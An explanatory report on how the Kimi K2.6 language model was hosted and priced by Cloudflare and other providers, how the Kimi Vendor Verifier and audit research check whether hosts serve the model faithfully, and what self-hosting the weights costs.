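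In August 2026, Cloudflare listed K2.6 at the same prices as Moonshot: $0.95 for new input, $0.16 for cached input and $4.00 for output. Cloudflare converts these prices into "neurons", its unit of GPU work, at $0.011 per thousand. Every account gets 10,000 free neurons a day, worth 11 cents, but K2.6 required a paid plan or prepaid credits, according to CostBench's *Cloudflare Workers AI Pricing 2026* (2026). On the paid plan, the daily allowance would cover about a seventh of the 50-turn coding session that costs $0.75.

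Developers moving from K2.5 had to change two names in their code. The setting that controls reasoning changed from "enable_thinking" to "thinking", and the field containing the model's reasoning changed from "reasoning_content" to "reasoning". Code that still read the old field would get nothing. Other hosts used different names. Doubleword, a smaller host, used "enable_thinking" for K2.6, so switching hosts could also mean changing code, even though the weights were the same.

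### Why one day was enough

K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5 but different parameter values, so software that can load and run one model can also run the other. A host that already served K2.5 mainly had to swap the files and test the result. Some companies also started early. Fireworks, for example, created its K2.6 entry on 17 April, three days before the release.

Cloudflare had done most of its work for K2.5. Workers AI had concentrated on smaller models until March 2026, when Chen, Flansburg and colleagues announced K2.5 in *Powering the agents* as the platform's first very large model. They had tested it for several weeks on Cloudflare's internal tools and written custom GPU code for it.

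Cloudflare's process for getting a new model onto its machines is largely automatic. In 2025, Cloudflare explained that when its scheduling system first assigns a model to a machine, the machine downloads the weights from Cloudflare's storage and keeps a copy. The serving software then loads the weights into the GPUs' memory. For K2.5, the software could start answering requests in under 20 seconds.

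### How Cloudflare's system handles a request

*Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, published by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov four days before K2.6 came out, describes the system later used to run K2.6.

**Splitting the model.** K2.5's weights take up about 560 gigabytes, and an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, has about 80 gigabytes of memory. Seven H100s would hold the weights with no room for anything else, so the minimum is eight. Cloudflare can divide the model in several ways:

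- In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next.
- In tensor parallelism, the GPUs divide up the grids within each layer and work on the same token together.
- In expert parallelism, different GPUs hold different experts.

With pipeline parallelism, GPUs can sit idle while they wait for an earlier stage, and tensor parallelism requires GPUs to exchange results constantly. Cloudflare found that combining pipeline and tensor parallelism gave the best balance for most models.

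**Separating prefill from decode**

The system first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill can process many tokens at once, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the GPU calculates. Decode has to fetch weights from memory for every new token, so its speed depends mostly on memory speed. If one machine does both, long prompts delay answers already under way.

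Cloudflare therefore uses separate groups of machines for the two stages. A prefill machine reads the prompt and stores its intermediate results in the KV cache. A decode machine fetches that cache and starts writing. A load balancer estimates how many tokens each machine is handling and spreads new requests accordingly. After the change, the 90th-percentile time per output token, which reflects the slower responses, fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30. Cloudflare used the same number of GPUs, although traffic had increased.

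Cache hits depend on stored results from earlier prompts. Cloudflare used Mooncake, Moonshot's own software, to share these results among GPUs. Mooncake can also move old results from GPU memory to ordinary solid-state drives, which have room to keep them longer.

Cloudflare's equivalent of Moonshot's "prompt_cache_key" is a label called "x-session-affinity", which helps Cloudflare route every request in a conversation to the same region. Any machine in a cluster can fetch the shared results, so requests don't have to return to the same machine.

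When Cloudflare's heaviest internal users adopted the label, the share of their input that hit the cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%, which halved the share that needed fresh processing. At K2.6's prices, the same improvement would cut the average cost of a million input tokens from 48 cents to 32.

For K2.5, Cloudflare also used a small "draft" model that proposes several tokens at a time. The large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one, and rejects any that don't match its own predictions. This works especially well for tool calls, because much of their format is predictable. A draft model made for K2.5 might predict K2.6's tokens less accurately, but K2.6 would still check them, so this would reduce speed but not quality.

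A shared service can still run out of capacity, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged that Workers AI can't strictly guarantee to process every request immediately. Customers who could wait had the option to queue K2.5 requests, which usually finished within five minutes in internal tests.

#### Later savings

Cloudflare kept working on the system after K2.6's launch. In August, its *Smaller, faster, safer* described storing the KV cache for decoding in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. One K2.6 deployment could then hold about 1.37 million tokens of conversation instead of 686,000, and handle 64 requests at once instead of 32. Each request ran slightly slower, but the deployment's peak output rose by 41% and the cost per token fell by about 30%. Cloudflare's tests found almost no change in accuracy. The largest drop on the standard tests was one point, on MMLU-Pro.

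Customers didn't see that saving in the price, which was still the same as Moonshot's that month.

In April, Cloudflare described running K2.5 on its own program, Infire. By August, according to that month's article, its production traffic had moved to SGLang, an open-source alternative that Cloudflare considered the fastest available. Cloudflare didn't specify which of the two served K2.6 on 20 April.

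### How much Cloudflare said it saved

Cloudflare's main evidence that Kimi was cheap to run came from its own use of K2.5. One of its agents checks the company's code for security flaws and processes more than 7 billion tokens a day. It had found more than 15 confirmed problems in a single codebase. Chen and colleagues estimated that this job would have cost $2.4 million a year with a "mid-tier proprietary model", and that K2.5 on Workers AI cut the cost by 77%.

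The seller's engineers called this estimate of their own product "rough math", and they didn't name the model they compared it with. But the figures are possible. They work out at about 94 cents per million tokens for the proprietary model and 22 cents for K2.5. At K2.5's list prices, an average of 22 cents requires more than three-quarters of the input to come from the cache and output to make up no more than 4% of all tokens. An agent that mostly rereads code could easily meet both conditions, but a chatbot couldn't, so its owner shouldn't expect to save 77%.

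The saving would also have been smaller with K2.6. For the same tokens, the higher prices would have reduced it to about 65%.

### The other first-day hosts

Some companies that offered K2.6 on 20 April ran the model themselves, while others were gateways. A developer has one account with a gateway, which forwards each request to one of several hosts.

Fireworks AI hosted K2.6 and called it a "day-0 release" in a post on X, which also thanked the team at Notion, a maker of note-taking software, for working on it at the same speed. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, announced K2.6 on its AI Gateway the same day in a post by Korman (2026). The coding-tool company Kilo also offered it at launch, according to Kilo's *Kimi K2.6 Has Arrived*.

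Novita probably hosted the model on its first day too. Vercel dates Novita's version 20 April, although that may just be the date Moonshot released the model. SiliconFlow's listing is dated 21 April. Ollama, known for software that runs models on personal computers, had tried K2.6 early enough for its co-founder Michael Chiang to praise it in Kilo's launch post, but it may not have offered the model to customers the same day.

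NVIDIA began its trial service on 29 April, running the model on vLLM, an open-source serving program similar to SGLang. Microsoft sold access to K2.6 through Fireworks, and Baseten, DeepInfra, Parasail, Doubleword and the gateway OpenRouter also offered it, though any of these may have started after the first day. By June, the comparison site LLM Reference counted eight providers.

### What the hosts charged

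The prices below come from different months, because hosts changed their prices and some had left the market by the autumn. DeepInfra's rates come from its own page, Fireworks' and Alibaba's from the comparison site CloudPrice, and SiliconFlow's from TypingMind, which makes a chat app. The last column shows what the 50-turn coding session would cost at each host's rates, assuming the cache always works.

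| Seller | Date of price | Cached input | New input | Output | 50-turn session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | April 2026 | $0.16 | $0.95 | $4.00 | $0.75 |
| SiliconFlow | April 2026 | $0.16 | $0.95 | $4.00 | $0.75 |
| OpenRouter, lowest price | June 2026 | Not given | $0.73 | $3.49 | – |
| Fireworks | July 2026 | $0.16 | $0.95 | $4.00 | $0.75 |
| Alibaba | July 2026 | Not given | $0.894 | $3.71 | – |
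| Cloudflare | August 2026 | $0.16 | $0.95 | $4.00 | $0.75 |
| DeepInfra, standard | August 2026 | $0.15 | $0.75 | $3.50 | $0.68 |
| DeepInfra, Flex | August 2026 | $0.12 | $0.60 | $2.80 | $0.54 |
| DeepInfra, Priority | August 2026 | $0.225 | $1.125 | $5.25 | $1.01 |
| Novita | November 2026 | $0.16 | $0.80 | $3.40 | $0.71 |

Cloudflare, Fireworks and SiliconFlow matched Moonshot's prices to the cent, and several other hosts undercut them. Novita's rates look about 15% cheaper, but it gave no extra discount on cached input, so the coding session costs only 4% less there. DeepInfra's standard rate for new input was 21% below Moonshot's, and the session costs 9% less there. For an agent, a host with a lower headline price but a poor cache could easily cost more.

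Hosts can charge less than Moonshot because they don't have to pay for the licence, for research or for training the next model. They also sell nearly the same product, and developers can switch easily. Vercel lets developers rank hosts automatically by price.

Prices differed partly because the service did. DeepInfra charged 20% less for its Flex tier and 50% more for Priority. Alibaba's batch price was half its standard one. Fireworks sold a faster version of K2.6 at $2.00 for input and $8.00 for output, according to TypingMind's *Kimi K2.6 Fast*. This was twice the price of the standard version, which used the same weights. DeepInfra's own guide, summarised in Plushcap's *Best Kimi K2.6 API Providers for Developers (2026)* (2026), recommended Fireworks for quick first responses, Parasail for cheap batch work and DeepInfra for keeping production costs down. DeepInfra has a commercial interest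 in that last recommendation.

### What each side gained

Moonshot earned nothing from K2.6's hosts because the public licence had no hosting rule like K3's. Customers who chose a host didn't pay Moonshot either. In return, the model reached developers who already had accounts at Cloudflare, Vercel or Fireworks, in the week when they were most curious about it. The hosts could also handle work that Moonshot lacked the capacity for.

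Hosts want to be ready on the first day because developers often stay with the host where they first try a new model. Cloudflare had another reason, since customers who run their model there are more likely to buy its storage, databases and other tools for building agents. The company had already made K2.5 the default model in its starter kit for agents.

Cloudflare's customers could use Kimi K2.6 through their existing supplier and bill, without sending their prompts to Moonshot. This matters to a company whose lawyers have already approved Cloudflare but won't approve a new supplier in Beijing. Cloudflare's Workers AI runs its models in data centres near the user, which can also shorten the wait for an answer.

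Using the model through a well-known company doesn't guarantee that the data stays with that company, however. Microsoft warns customers who use *FW-Kimi-K2.6* that their data will leave Microsoft's systems for Fireworks, and that Microsoft's documentation on where it keeps data doesn't apply. A gateway can send a request to any of its hosts, including Moonshot. Vercel's customers can prevent this with a list of permitted hosts, or can restrict requests to hosts that promise not to retain data. If a host fails, Vercel's gateway can switch only to others on the list, so a shorter list gives customers less protection.

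On shared machines, hundreds of customers' requests may use the same KV cache, which creates a smaller risk that a bookkeeping error could let one request read another's data. Cloudflare built a check that labels each section of the cache and stops a request if the labels don't match. The check reduced speed by less than 1% in Cloudflare's tests, but in August the company was still enabling it one deployment at a time.

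### How long the hosts kept K2.6

Fireworks and Baseten stopped selling K2.6 by the token five months after its release, but Moonshot was still serving it to existing customers in December.

| Seller | End of pay-per-token access | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 25 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 |
| Baseten | 25 September 2026 | – |
| Doubleword | 30 October 2026 | GLM-5.3, or Kimi K3 to stay with Kimi |
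| Cloudflare | 20 November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3 |
| Moonshot | End of December 2026 (planned) | K3 series |

Cloudflare gave its customers about two weeks' notice before withdrawing K2.6. On 5 November it announced the withdrawal for 15 November, and it later moved the date to 20 November, according to Releasebot's *Cloudflare AI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the notice. From that date, requests for K2.6 would fail with error 410, the web's code for something permanently removed. None of the replacements Cloudflare suggested was a Kimi model. Three of the hosts recommended GLM-5.3, which comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

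Baseten publicly announced its withdrawal in its *Changelog* (2026) on 13 September, only 12 days ahead, although its general policy is to give 30 days' notice. It also emails affected customers, so they may have heard sooner.

Baseten also dropped DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same day, and Cloudflare's November list also included versions of V4 Pro and V4 Flash that were about three months old. A host has to keep a model loaded to offer it by the token, and a model of K2.6's size occupies at least eight H100s, or their equivalent, even when few people are using it. Once customers move to newer models, the host can earn more by using those GPUs for something else.

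Cloudflare had handled K2.5 differently. When it withdrew that model on 30 May, it planned to redirect requests to K2.6 automatically (*Planned model deprecations on Workers AI*, 2026). Customers who ignored the notice would keep getting answers, but from a more expensive model. Returning an error would be more disruptive, but it would not raise customers' bills without their noticing.

The weights stay downloadable after a host withdraws the model, and some hosts will still run them for individual customers. Fireworks continues to offer K2.6 on dedicated GPUs, each reserved for one customer, and Baseten lets customers move a withdrawn model to a dedicated deployment. This suits a business with heavy, steady traffic or its own fine-tuned version. It is much less useful to someone who spent a few dollars a month on tokens, because a dedicated GPU costs money even when idle.

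Such a customer needs another host that still sells K2.6 by the token. In November, only Moonshot and Novita still offered it through Vercel's gateway. If Moonshot retires the model as planned, Novita will be the only host left there.

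## How can a user tell whether a host runs the model correctly?

Every host of K2.6 starts from the same weights, but their answers can still differ. The host's software converts each request into the text format the model learned in training, chooses tokens from the model's predictions, and turns those tokens into a reply. A mistake in any of these steps can make the model seem less capable than it is.

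### How the same weights give different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the host's software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two settings, temperature and top-p, control the choice. A lower temperature makes the software pick the most likely tokens more often. Top-p excludes unlikely tokens, so at 0.95 the software picks only from the most likely tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. Moonshot specifies a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking mode.

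After K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, users often reported strange benchmark scores. Moonshot AI traced many of these to wrong sampling settings, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The company then enforced the right settings on its own API and began checking that customers' programs sent back the model's earlier reasoning. But subtler differences remained. On one benchmark, results from an outside host's API differed sharply from Moonshot's, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread.

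If software drops the model's reasoning text during a series of tool calls, the model loses its plan. Software that mishandles an empty reasoning field can also insert the word "none" into the conversation and confuse the model. Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap* reports that this happened with K2.5.

Tool calls are especially fragile, because the host's software has to recognise them in the model's output and pass them on in the right form. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run an earlier K2 model on vLLM, the open-source serving program. Only 218 tool calls worked, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The engineer found three faults:

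- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the conversation as plain text.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM changed its format, and a piece of code ended up in the prompt.
- vLLM discarded valid tool calls if their ID lacked the expected prefix.

After Moonshot corrected the formatting files it distributes with the model, 1,007 calls worked. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that weren't included in the current request. Moonshot's API blocks such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM didn't have at the time.

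Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* attributes most quality problems to the software that formats requests and reads replies, rather than to quantization, which users often blame. K2.6's weights are already in 4-bit form, so a host has little to gain by shrinking them further. It can still convert them to a different 4-bit format, as in NVIDIA's NVFP4 version, but this may round them a second time.

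A host can also shrink the KV cache, as Cloudflare did. The settings in SGLang's guide to K2.6 do this by default on AMD chips, which slightly reduces accuracy. A bug in the cache is more serious, because the model works from a faulty record of the conversation, and the errors may appear only in long answers.

Some apparent model failures are server failures. When Fireworks was overloaded after launching K2.5, a configuration error made it send empty replies marked as successful, so customers' programs didn't retry.

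### What the Kimi Vendor Verifier tests

Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier with K2.6. This open-source test suite lets users compare a host's results with those of Moonshot's own API. An earlier version, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, tested only tool calls.

The new suite starts with a settings check, which a host must pass before the other tests begin. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, an adaptation for another testing toolkit, sends 11 tiny requests in each mode. One leaves out all the settings, five set one of them to its correct value, and five set one to a wrong value. The host should accept the first six and reject the other five with error 400, because a host that silently accepts a wrong temperature may return worse answers without the customer knowing why.

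A host can fail this check and still run the model well. Fireworks, for example, used Moonshot's recommended settings for K2.5 by default but deliberately let customers change them. The rules can also be unclear. For K3, DigitalOcean at first rejected every temperature except 1. Moonshot then explained that hosts should accept any value from 0 to 1, because the model would sample at 1 anyway.

The remaining tests look for different faults:

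| Test | What the model has to do | Likely fault if it does badly | Moonshot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | Read text in images | Broken image handling | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions shown as images | Images prepared wrongly for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | Cache bugs or damage from quantization | 98.4 |
| Tool-call test | Decide when to call a tool, and fill in the call | Missing, unnecessary or malformed calls | Compared answer by answer |
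| SWE-Bench | Fix problems in real software | Errors that build up over a long agent task | Not given |

OCRBench takes about five minutes and catches obvious faults early. AIME takes much longer, because the model attempts each problem 32 times and can write up to 98,304 tokens per attempt. A short test could miss a cache bug that appears only after thousands of tokens.

Moonshot doesn't give pass marks for the first three tests, so users have to allow for chance. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, each attempted 32 times, for a total of 960 attempts. At a score of 98.4, chance typically moves the result by up to 0.4 points. A host that scores 98.0 may be running the model correctly, but a score of 95 would suggest a fault.

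Users can't run Moonshot's SWE-Bench test themselves. The company kept it private because it depends on Moonshot's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code.

### How the tool-call score works

The tool-call test sends the same requests to the host and to Moonshot's API, then compares when each one calls a tool. Precision is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's API also made. Recall is the share of the official API's calls that the host also made. The F1 score combines them:

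F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the vLLM engineer's final run, the model made 1,325 tool calls. Moonshot's API made 1,274, and the published percentages imply that about 1,086 requests produced a call on both. So:

- Precision: 1,086 ÷ 1,325 = 82.0%
- Recall: 1,086 ÷ 1,274 = 85.2%
- F1: 83.6%

This was a good result. The model's choices are partly random, so even the results from Moonshot's own API vary between runs. When Moonshot tested its API repeatedly on this model, the average F1 was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%. Moonshot therefore set the acceptable level at 80%.

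F1 measures only whether the model calls tools at the right times, so the test also reports schema accuracy, the share of calls that meet the tool's format requirements. Schema accuracy in the vLLM run was only 76% (1,007 of 1,325 calls). An agent on that system would have called tools at the right times, but about a quarter of its calls would have failed.

### Results for named hosts

Moonshot promised a public leaderboard when it launched the new verifier, but it doesn't appear to have published one for K2.6. Its repository has results for two earlier models, K2 Thinking and K2-0905 (the September 2025 version of K2). Moonshot dates both sets 15 November 2025 and gives exact F1 scores only for hosts below the acceptable level.

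| Host | K2 Thinking: F1 | Correct format | K2-0905: F1 | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 73% or more | 100% | 80% or more | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 73% or more | 98.96% | 80% or more | 99.77% |
| DeepInfra | 73% or more | 86.91% | 80% or more | 100% |
| Together | 73% or more | 84.63% | 80% or more | 71.96% |
| Novita | 72.22% | 96.46% | 80% or more | 100% |
| Chutes | 68.10% | 83.05% | 80% or more | 96.70% |
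| Baseten | – | – | 80% or more | 72.49% |
| Groq | – | – | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | – | – | 50.60% | 84.47% |

The acceptable level was 73% for K2 Thinking, because repeated runs on the official API matched each other less often with that model. Novita fell short by less than a percentage point. Chutes made 3,657 tool calls with K2 Thinking, nearly twice as many as Moonshot's API. Nebius made only 644 with K2-0905, about half as many as Moonshot's API.

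These results are weak evidence of how well the same hosts run K2.6. In tests from the same date, DeepInfra formatted every call correctly with one model but only 87% of calls with the other. The hosts have also had time to fix their software since then.

More recent verifier results come from the hosts themselves. Fireworks says its K2.5 matched the official API. DigitalOcean reported in July 2026 that the verifier initially found 30 failures with its K3. Of these, 26 came from one missing feature, which lets customers add tools during a conversation. DigitalOcean says it passed every test in a later run.

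A user can compare hosts on Artificial Analysis' independent accuracy index, at least for K3. The index combines tests of tool calling, expert-level questions and long documents, and gives each host's result as a percentage of a reference API's. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* put Databricks lowest at 95%, with Fireworks and DigitalOcean at 97%, Baseten at 98% and Together at 101%. A score above 100% is probably luck, so differences of a point or two mean little.

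Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* has no accuracy index. It labels DeepInfra's version FP4 and SiliconFlow's FP8, but a user can't tell from these labels which is more accurate, because K2.6's original weights are 4-bit and an 8-bit format can hold more detail than they contain.

### Fixes and early access

Moonshot also works with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers, the three serving programs it recommends for K2.6. A fix to one of these programs can help every host that uses it, not just the customers of a host that made its own private fix.

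The company also gives some hosts early access, so they can test a model before customers use it. Baseten received K3's weights before their public release and reran the verifier after each round of speed improvements to check that the changes hadn't introduced errors.

For K3, vLLM's developers asked Moonshot to announce the model first and release the weights later. This gave them a finished model to test instead of one that might change until launch day (vLLM, 2026). Moonshot and the vLLM team both had to approve the companies that tested the preview software.

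Smaller hosts may not get this help. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* says Umans was outside Moonshot's partner programme and received no briefing before the release. Early access improves quality at the selected hosts but also gives them a head start.

### Can users trust the verifier?

Moonshot sells access to the same model as the hosts it tests, so it benefits if they look bad. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (Moonshot AI, 2025) uses the results to promote Moonshot's own API and cites an outside test by Andon Labs as confirmation that the official service was better at tool calls. Most of the verifier is public, so a host that disputes a result can repeat the test. Moonshot therefore has less control over the outcome than it would with a private test, but it still chooses the tests and supplies the reference answers.

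The full suite is also too slow for routine use. Moonshot's run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each. Someone testing a host's API doesn't need those machines but has to pay for the tokens. At K2.6's usual $4 per million output tokens, the AIME test alone would cost $377 if every answer reached the token limit.

A partial check costs much less. The settings check costs almost nothing. The public tool-call set, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, has 2,000 requests averaging about 4,300 characters, so the input would cost roughly $2 to $3 at Moonshot's rates, and the output would be extra. That set was built for K2 Thinking, so a K2.6 user needs the newer reference answers that Moonshot published with the verifier.

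Fireworks says the tool-call test runs only with thinking switched off. It also reports seeing K2.5's output become unstable when the model used thinking and tools together. A host could therefore pass the test and still have problems running agents that combine the two, as many do.

A dishonest host might also recognise the test requests and run the model properly only for those. The settings check would be easy to recognise because its prompt always asks the model to say "OK". Moonshot's own tests should be harder to recognise because it published only half of its 4,000 tool-call requests and tested many hosts through OpenRouter. Most of the known faults were accidents, though, and a host that doesn't know about a fault has little reason to cheat on the tests.

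User complaints can reveal a problem but rarely identify its cause. When someone says a host has made K2.6 worse, the cause may be a bad setting, a template bug or an overloaded server. Such a complaint is a reason to test the host, but not evidence that it has secretly switched models.

### Research on secretly switched models

A host could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a host might avoid detection, for example by randomly mixing answers from the real and substitute models or by using the real model only for benchmarks. The paper also discusses trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can prove which program is running. These could give customers stronger evidence, but only if hosts adopt them.

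There is some evidence that sellers switch models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints (individual models on sale) at three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which tries to identify a model from its characteristic answers. On medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API but only about 37% through the resellers. The paper warns that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution without proving it. The resellers didn't disclose where they got their models, so the findings shouldn't be applied to established hosts such as Cloudflare or Fireworks.

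Fingerprints are less useful for catching a host that serves a quantized (lower-precision) copy of the right model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, cite earlier work in which fingerprints failed to detect such copies. Their test generates many answers on a trusted copy of the model and checks where the host's answer ranks among them. If the host runs the same model, every rank should be equally likely.

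Honest hosts also use different settings, which can look like a switched model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two. They run the advertised model themselves and measure how surprising it finds each of the host's answers:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

A different temperature shifts all the scores together, so the researchers first find the temperature that best centres them. They then count the answers that still score above 3. A few are normal, but too many suggest that another model wrote some of the answers.

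In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested prompts for detecting a 4-bit copy of a small 16-bit model. The best prompt identified the copy from 42% of its answers. If a host used the copy for a tenth of its requests, about 4.2% of all answers would reveal it. An auditor would then need about 72 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing one such answer. Another prompt identified the copy from only 6% of its answers, barely above the false-alarm rate.

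*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses verifiable computation, in which the host has to prove how it produced an answer. The three approaches had these error rates:

| Method | What the host does | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | Uses another model for 10% of 200 requests | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | Uses a 4-bit copy for 10% of requests | About 72 requests needed with the best prompt | About 5% |
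| *IMMACULATE* | Uses an 8-bit copy | 1.3% to 10.3% per request | 1 in 100,000 |
| *IMMACULATE* | Uses another model | 42% to 99% per request | 1 in 100,000 |

With a 1.3% chance of catching the 8-bit copy on each request, an auditor would have a 95% chance of catching it after checking about 230 requests.

API-TAIL was worse at detecting close relatives of the advertised model. In one setting, it never detected the model's previous release when that release generated 10% of the answers. Hosts using 4-bit versions also passed when their answers were short. The older rank test and another established method did worse, detecting none of the 10% substitutions in the short-answer comparison.

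None of these error rates comes from a test on K2.6. API-TAIL audited models with about 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single GPU, and each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. An audit of K2.6 would need a trusted copy of the model, which has a trillion parameters.

Most customers would find it easier to send some of their own past jobs to both the host and Moonshot's API, several times each, and compare how many succeed. These jobs are harder for a host to recognise than a public benchmark. But only existing customers can still make this comparison, and only until Moonshot retires its K2.6 API. After that, they will need saved answers from the official API or a trusted copy of the weights.

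## What does it cost to run the weights on one's own hardware?

The licence lets anyone run K2.6's weights, but running them at a useful speed takes a server with at least 640 GB of fast memory. In late 2026, a typical one cost more than $300,000 to buy or about $32,000 a month to rent. Storing a copy of the weights takes only a large disk.

### How much memory the model needs

K2.6's weights take up about 595 GB, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, which is more than the 500 GB needed for a trillion parameters at 4 bits each. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code* lists the same total for K2.7 Code, which has the same architecture. The download takes about 80 minutes at one gigabit per second.

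The difference arises because Moonshot stores only the selectable experts in 4 bits. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, the attention mechanism, the shared experts and the image-reading part keep a higher precision. The 4-bit parameters also come in groups of 32, and each group needs a scale, a number that converts its coarse values back to their proper range. If the scales and the higher-precision parameters take 16 bits each, the model's dimensions give:

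- Selectable experts: 507 GB
- Their scales: 63 GB
- Everything else, about 12 billion parameters: 24 GB

That is almost exactly the size of the download.

Each conversation also needs memory for its KV cache. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates about 265 MiB for a conversation of 8,500 tokens, with the cache stored in 8-bit numbers. A conversation that filled K2.6's whole context window would need around 8 GB.

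K2.6 uses only 32 billion parameters for each token, but the server can't leave the rest on a disk, because different tokens use different experts. The experts chosen for a single token come to about 12 GB, and a solid-state drive that reads 7 GB a second would need 1.7 seconds to fetch them. A busy server also needs nearly all the experts at once. If tokens were spread evenly among the experts, 200 simultaneous conversations would use about 98% of them at every step.

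Some calculators give a much larger figure. ApX lists 1,862.65 GB of weights and recommends sixteen H200 chips because it assumes 16 bits for every parameter. That is the correct size for a 16-bit version if the unit is gibibytes, which are slightly larger than gigabytes (two trillion bytes is 1,862.65 gibibytes), but nobody needs to run that version. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the supercomputing centre Discoverer, makes a similar mistake when it describes Moonshot's main download as a 2 TB, 16-bit copy.

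### What a suitable server costs

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide* gives example commands for vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers. The first two examples run the model on one server with eight NVIDIA H200s, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total. The weights leave about 530 GB of that for conversations and the software itself. Four H200s have 564 GB, less than the weights take up.

K2.6 can also run on eight H100s, which just provide the roughly 640 GB of GPU memory that vLLM's recipe requires, though Hyperstack recommends that setup only for a quick test. Four of NVIDIA's newer B200s, with 720 GB in total, can hold NVIDIA's NVFP4 version.

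A server with eight H200s costs $320,000 to $420,000 to buy, and one with eight B200s costs $400,000 to $500,000, according to IntuitionLabs. The cloud company Spheron rented out H200s for $5.52 an hour each on 9 November 2026, or $44.16 for eight. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* reported slightly higher hourly prices for whole servers in July, at $47.76 from Amazon and $50.44 from CoreWeave. B200s cost more to rent, at $9.52 per chip-hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

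Spheron also offered H200s at a discounted "spot" rate of $3.35. Spot customers usually risk losing the machine to someone who will pay full price, so spot rentals suit batch jobs better than a service that has to stay up.

### Running K2.6 at home

Home users can shrink the model further, keep most of it in ordinary memory (RAM), or do both. ubergarm published several smaller versions on Hugging Face as *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF* and measured their perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts a sample of text.

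| Size | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 584 GB | 1.84 |
| 494 GB | 1.90 |
| 417 GB | 1.98 |
| 353 GB | 2.22 |
| 290 GB | 2.67 |
| 235 GB | 3.33 |

Shrinking the model does little damage at first, but below about 350 GB it gets worse quickly. ubergarm describes the smallest version as "only for the desperate". In *Kimi K2.6 - How to Run Locally*, Unsloth, which makes software for running and training open models, recommends a 2-bit version of about 350 GB. Perplexity doesn't measure how well any of these versions would handle a long coding task.

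KTransformers splits the full model, keeping the parts that every token uses on the GPU and most of the experts in RAM. For K2 Thinking, which is about the same size as K2.6, GitHub's *Running Kimi-K2-Thinking with SGLang and KT-Kernel* gives a minimum of one 48 GB GPU and 650 GB of RAM.

Moonshot AI measured K2.6 on a larger machine of this kind, with eight NVIDIA L20 cards and two Intel processors. It processed 640 input tokens a second and generated 24.5 output tokens a second while handling 48 requests at once. If 24.5 is the total across all requests, as such figures usually are, each user got about one token every two seconds. At 640 input tokens a second, the reply to the 20,000-token request that opens the 50-turn coding session would take about half a minute to start.

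Most figures for smaller machines are estimates, and they differ. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives an estimate of 1 to 2 tokens a second for the smallest version on a 24 GB card with 256 GB of RAM, and less than 1 if the computer has to read from a disk. Advice quoted in a Hacker News thread gives about 10 tokens a second for K2.5 on a similar machine. A blogger on DEV Community expects 7 to 10 for the 2-bit K2.6. That speed is enough for chat, but a reply with 16,000 tokens of reasoning would take about half an hour.

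### What SemiAnalysis measured

SemiAnalysis runs the model on real servers and works out the cost of a million tokens from the speed of each chip:

cost = price per chip-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip)

The results below are for requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. They come from a series of chip comparisons, including SemiAnalysis' page on the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which gives one result for K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code together.

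| Chip | Number format | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | INT4 | 39 | $1.19 |
| NVIDIA H200 | INT4 | 39 | $0.39 |
| NVIDIA B300 | FP4 | 38 | $0.15 |
| AMD MI355X | FP4 | 38 | $0.10 |
| NVIDIA B200 | FP4 | 38 | $0.04 |
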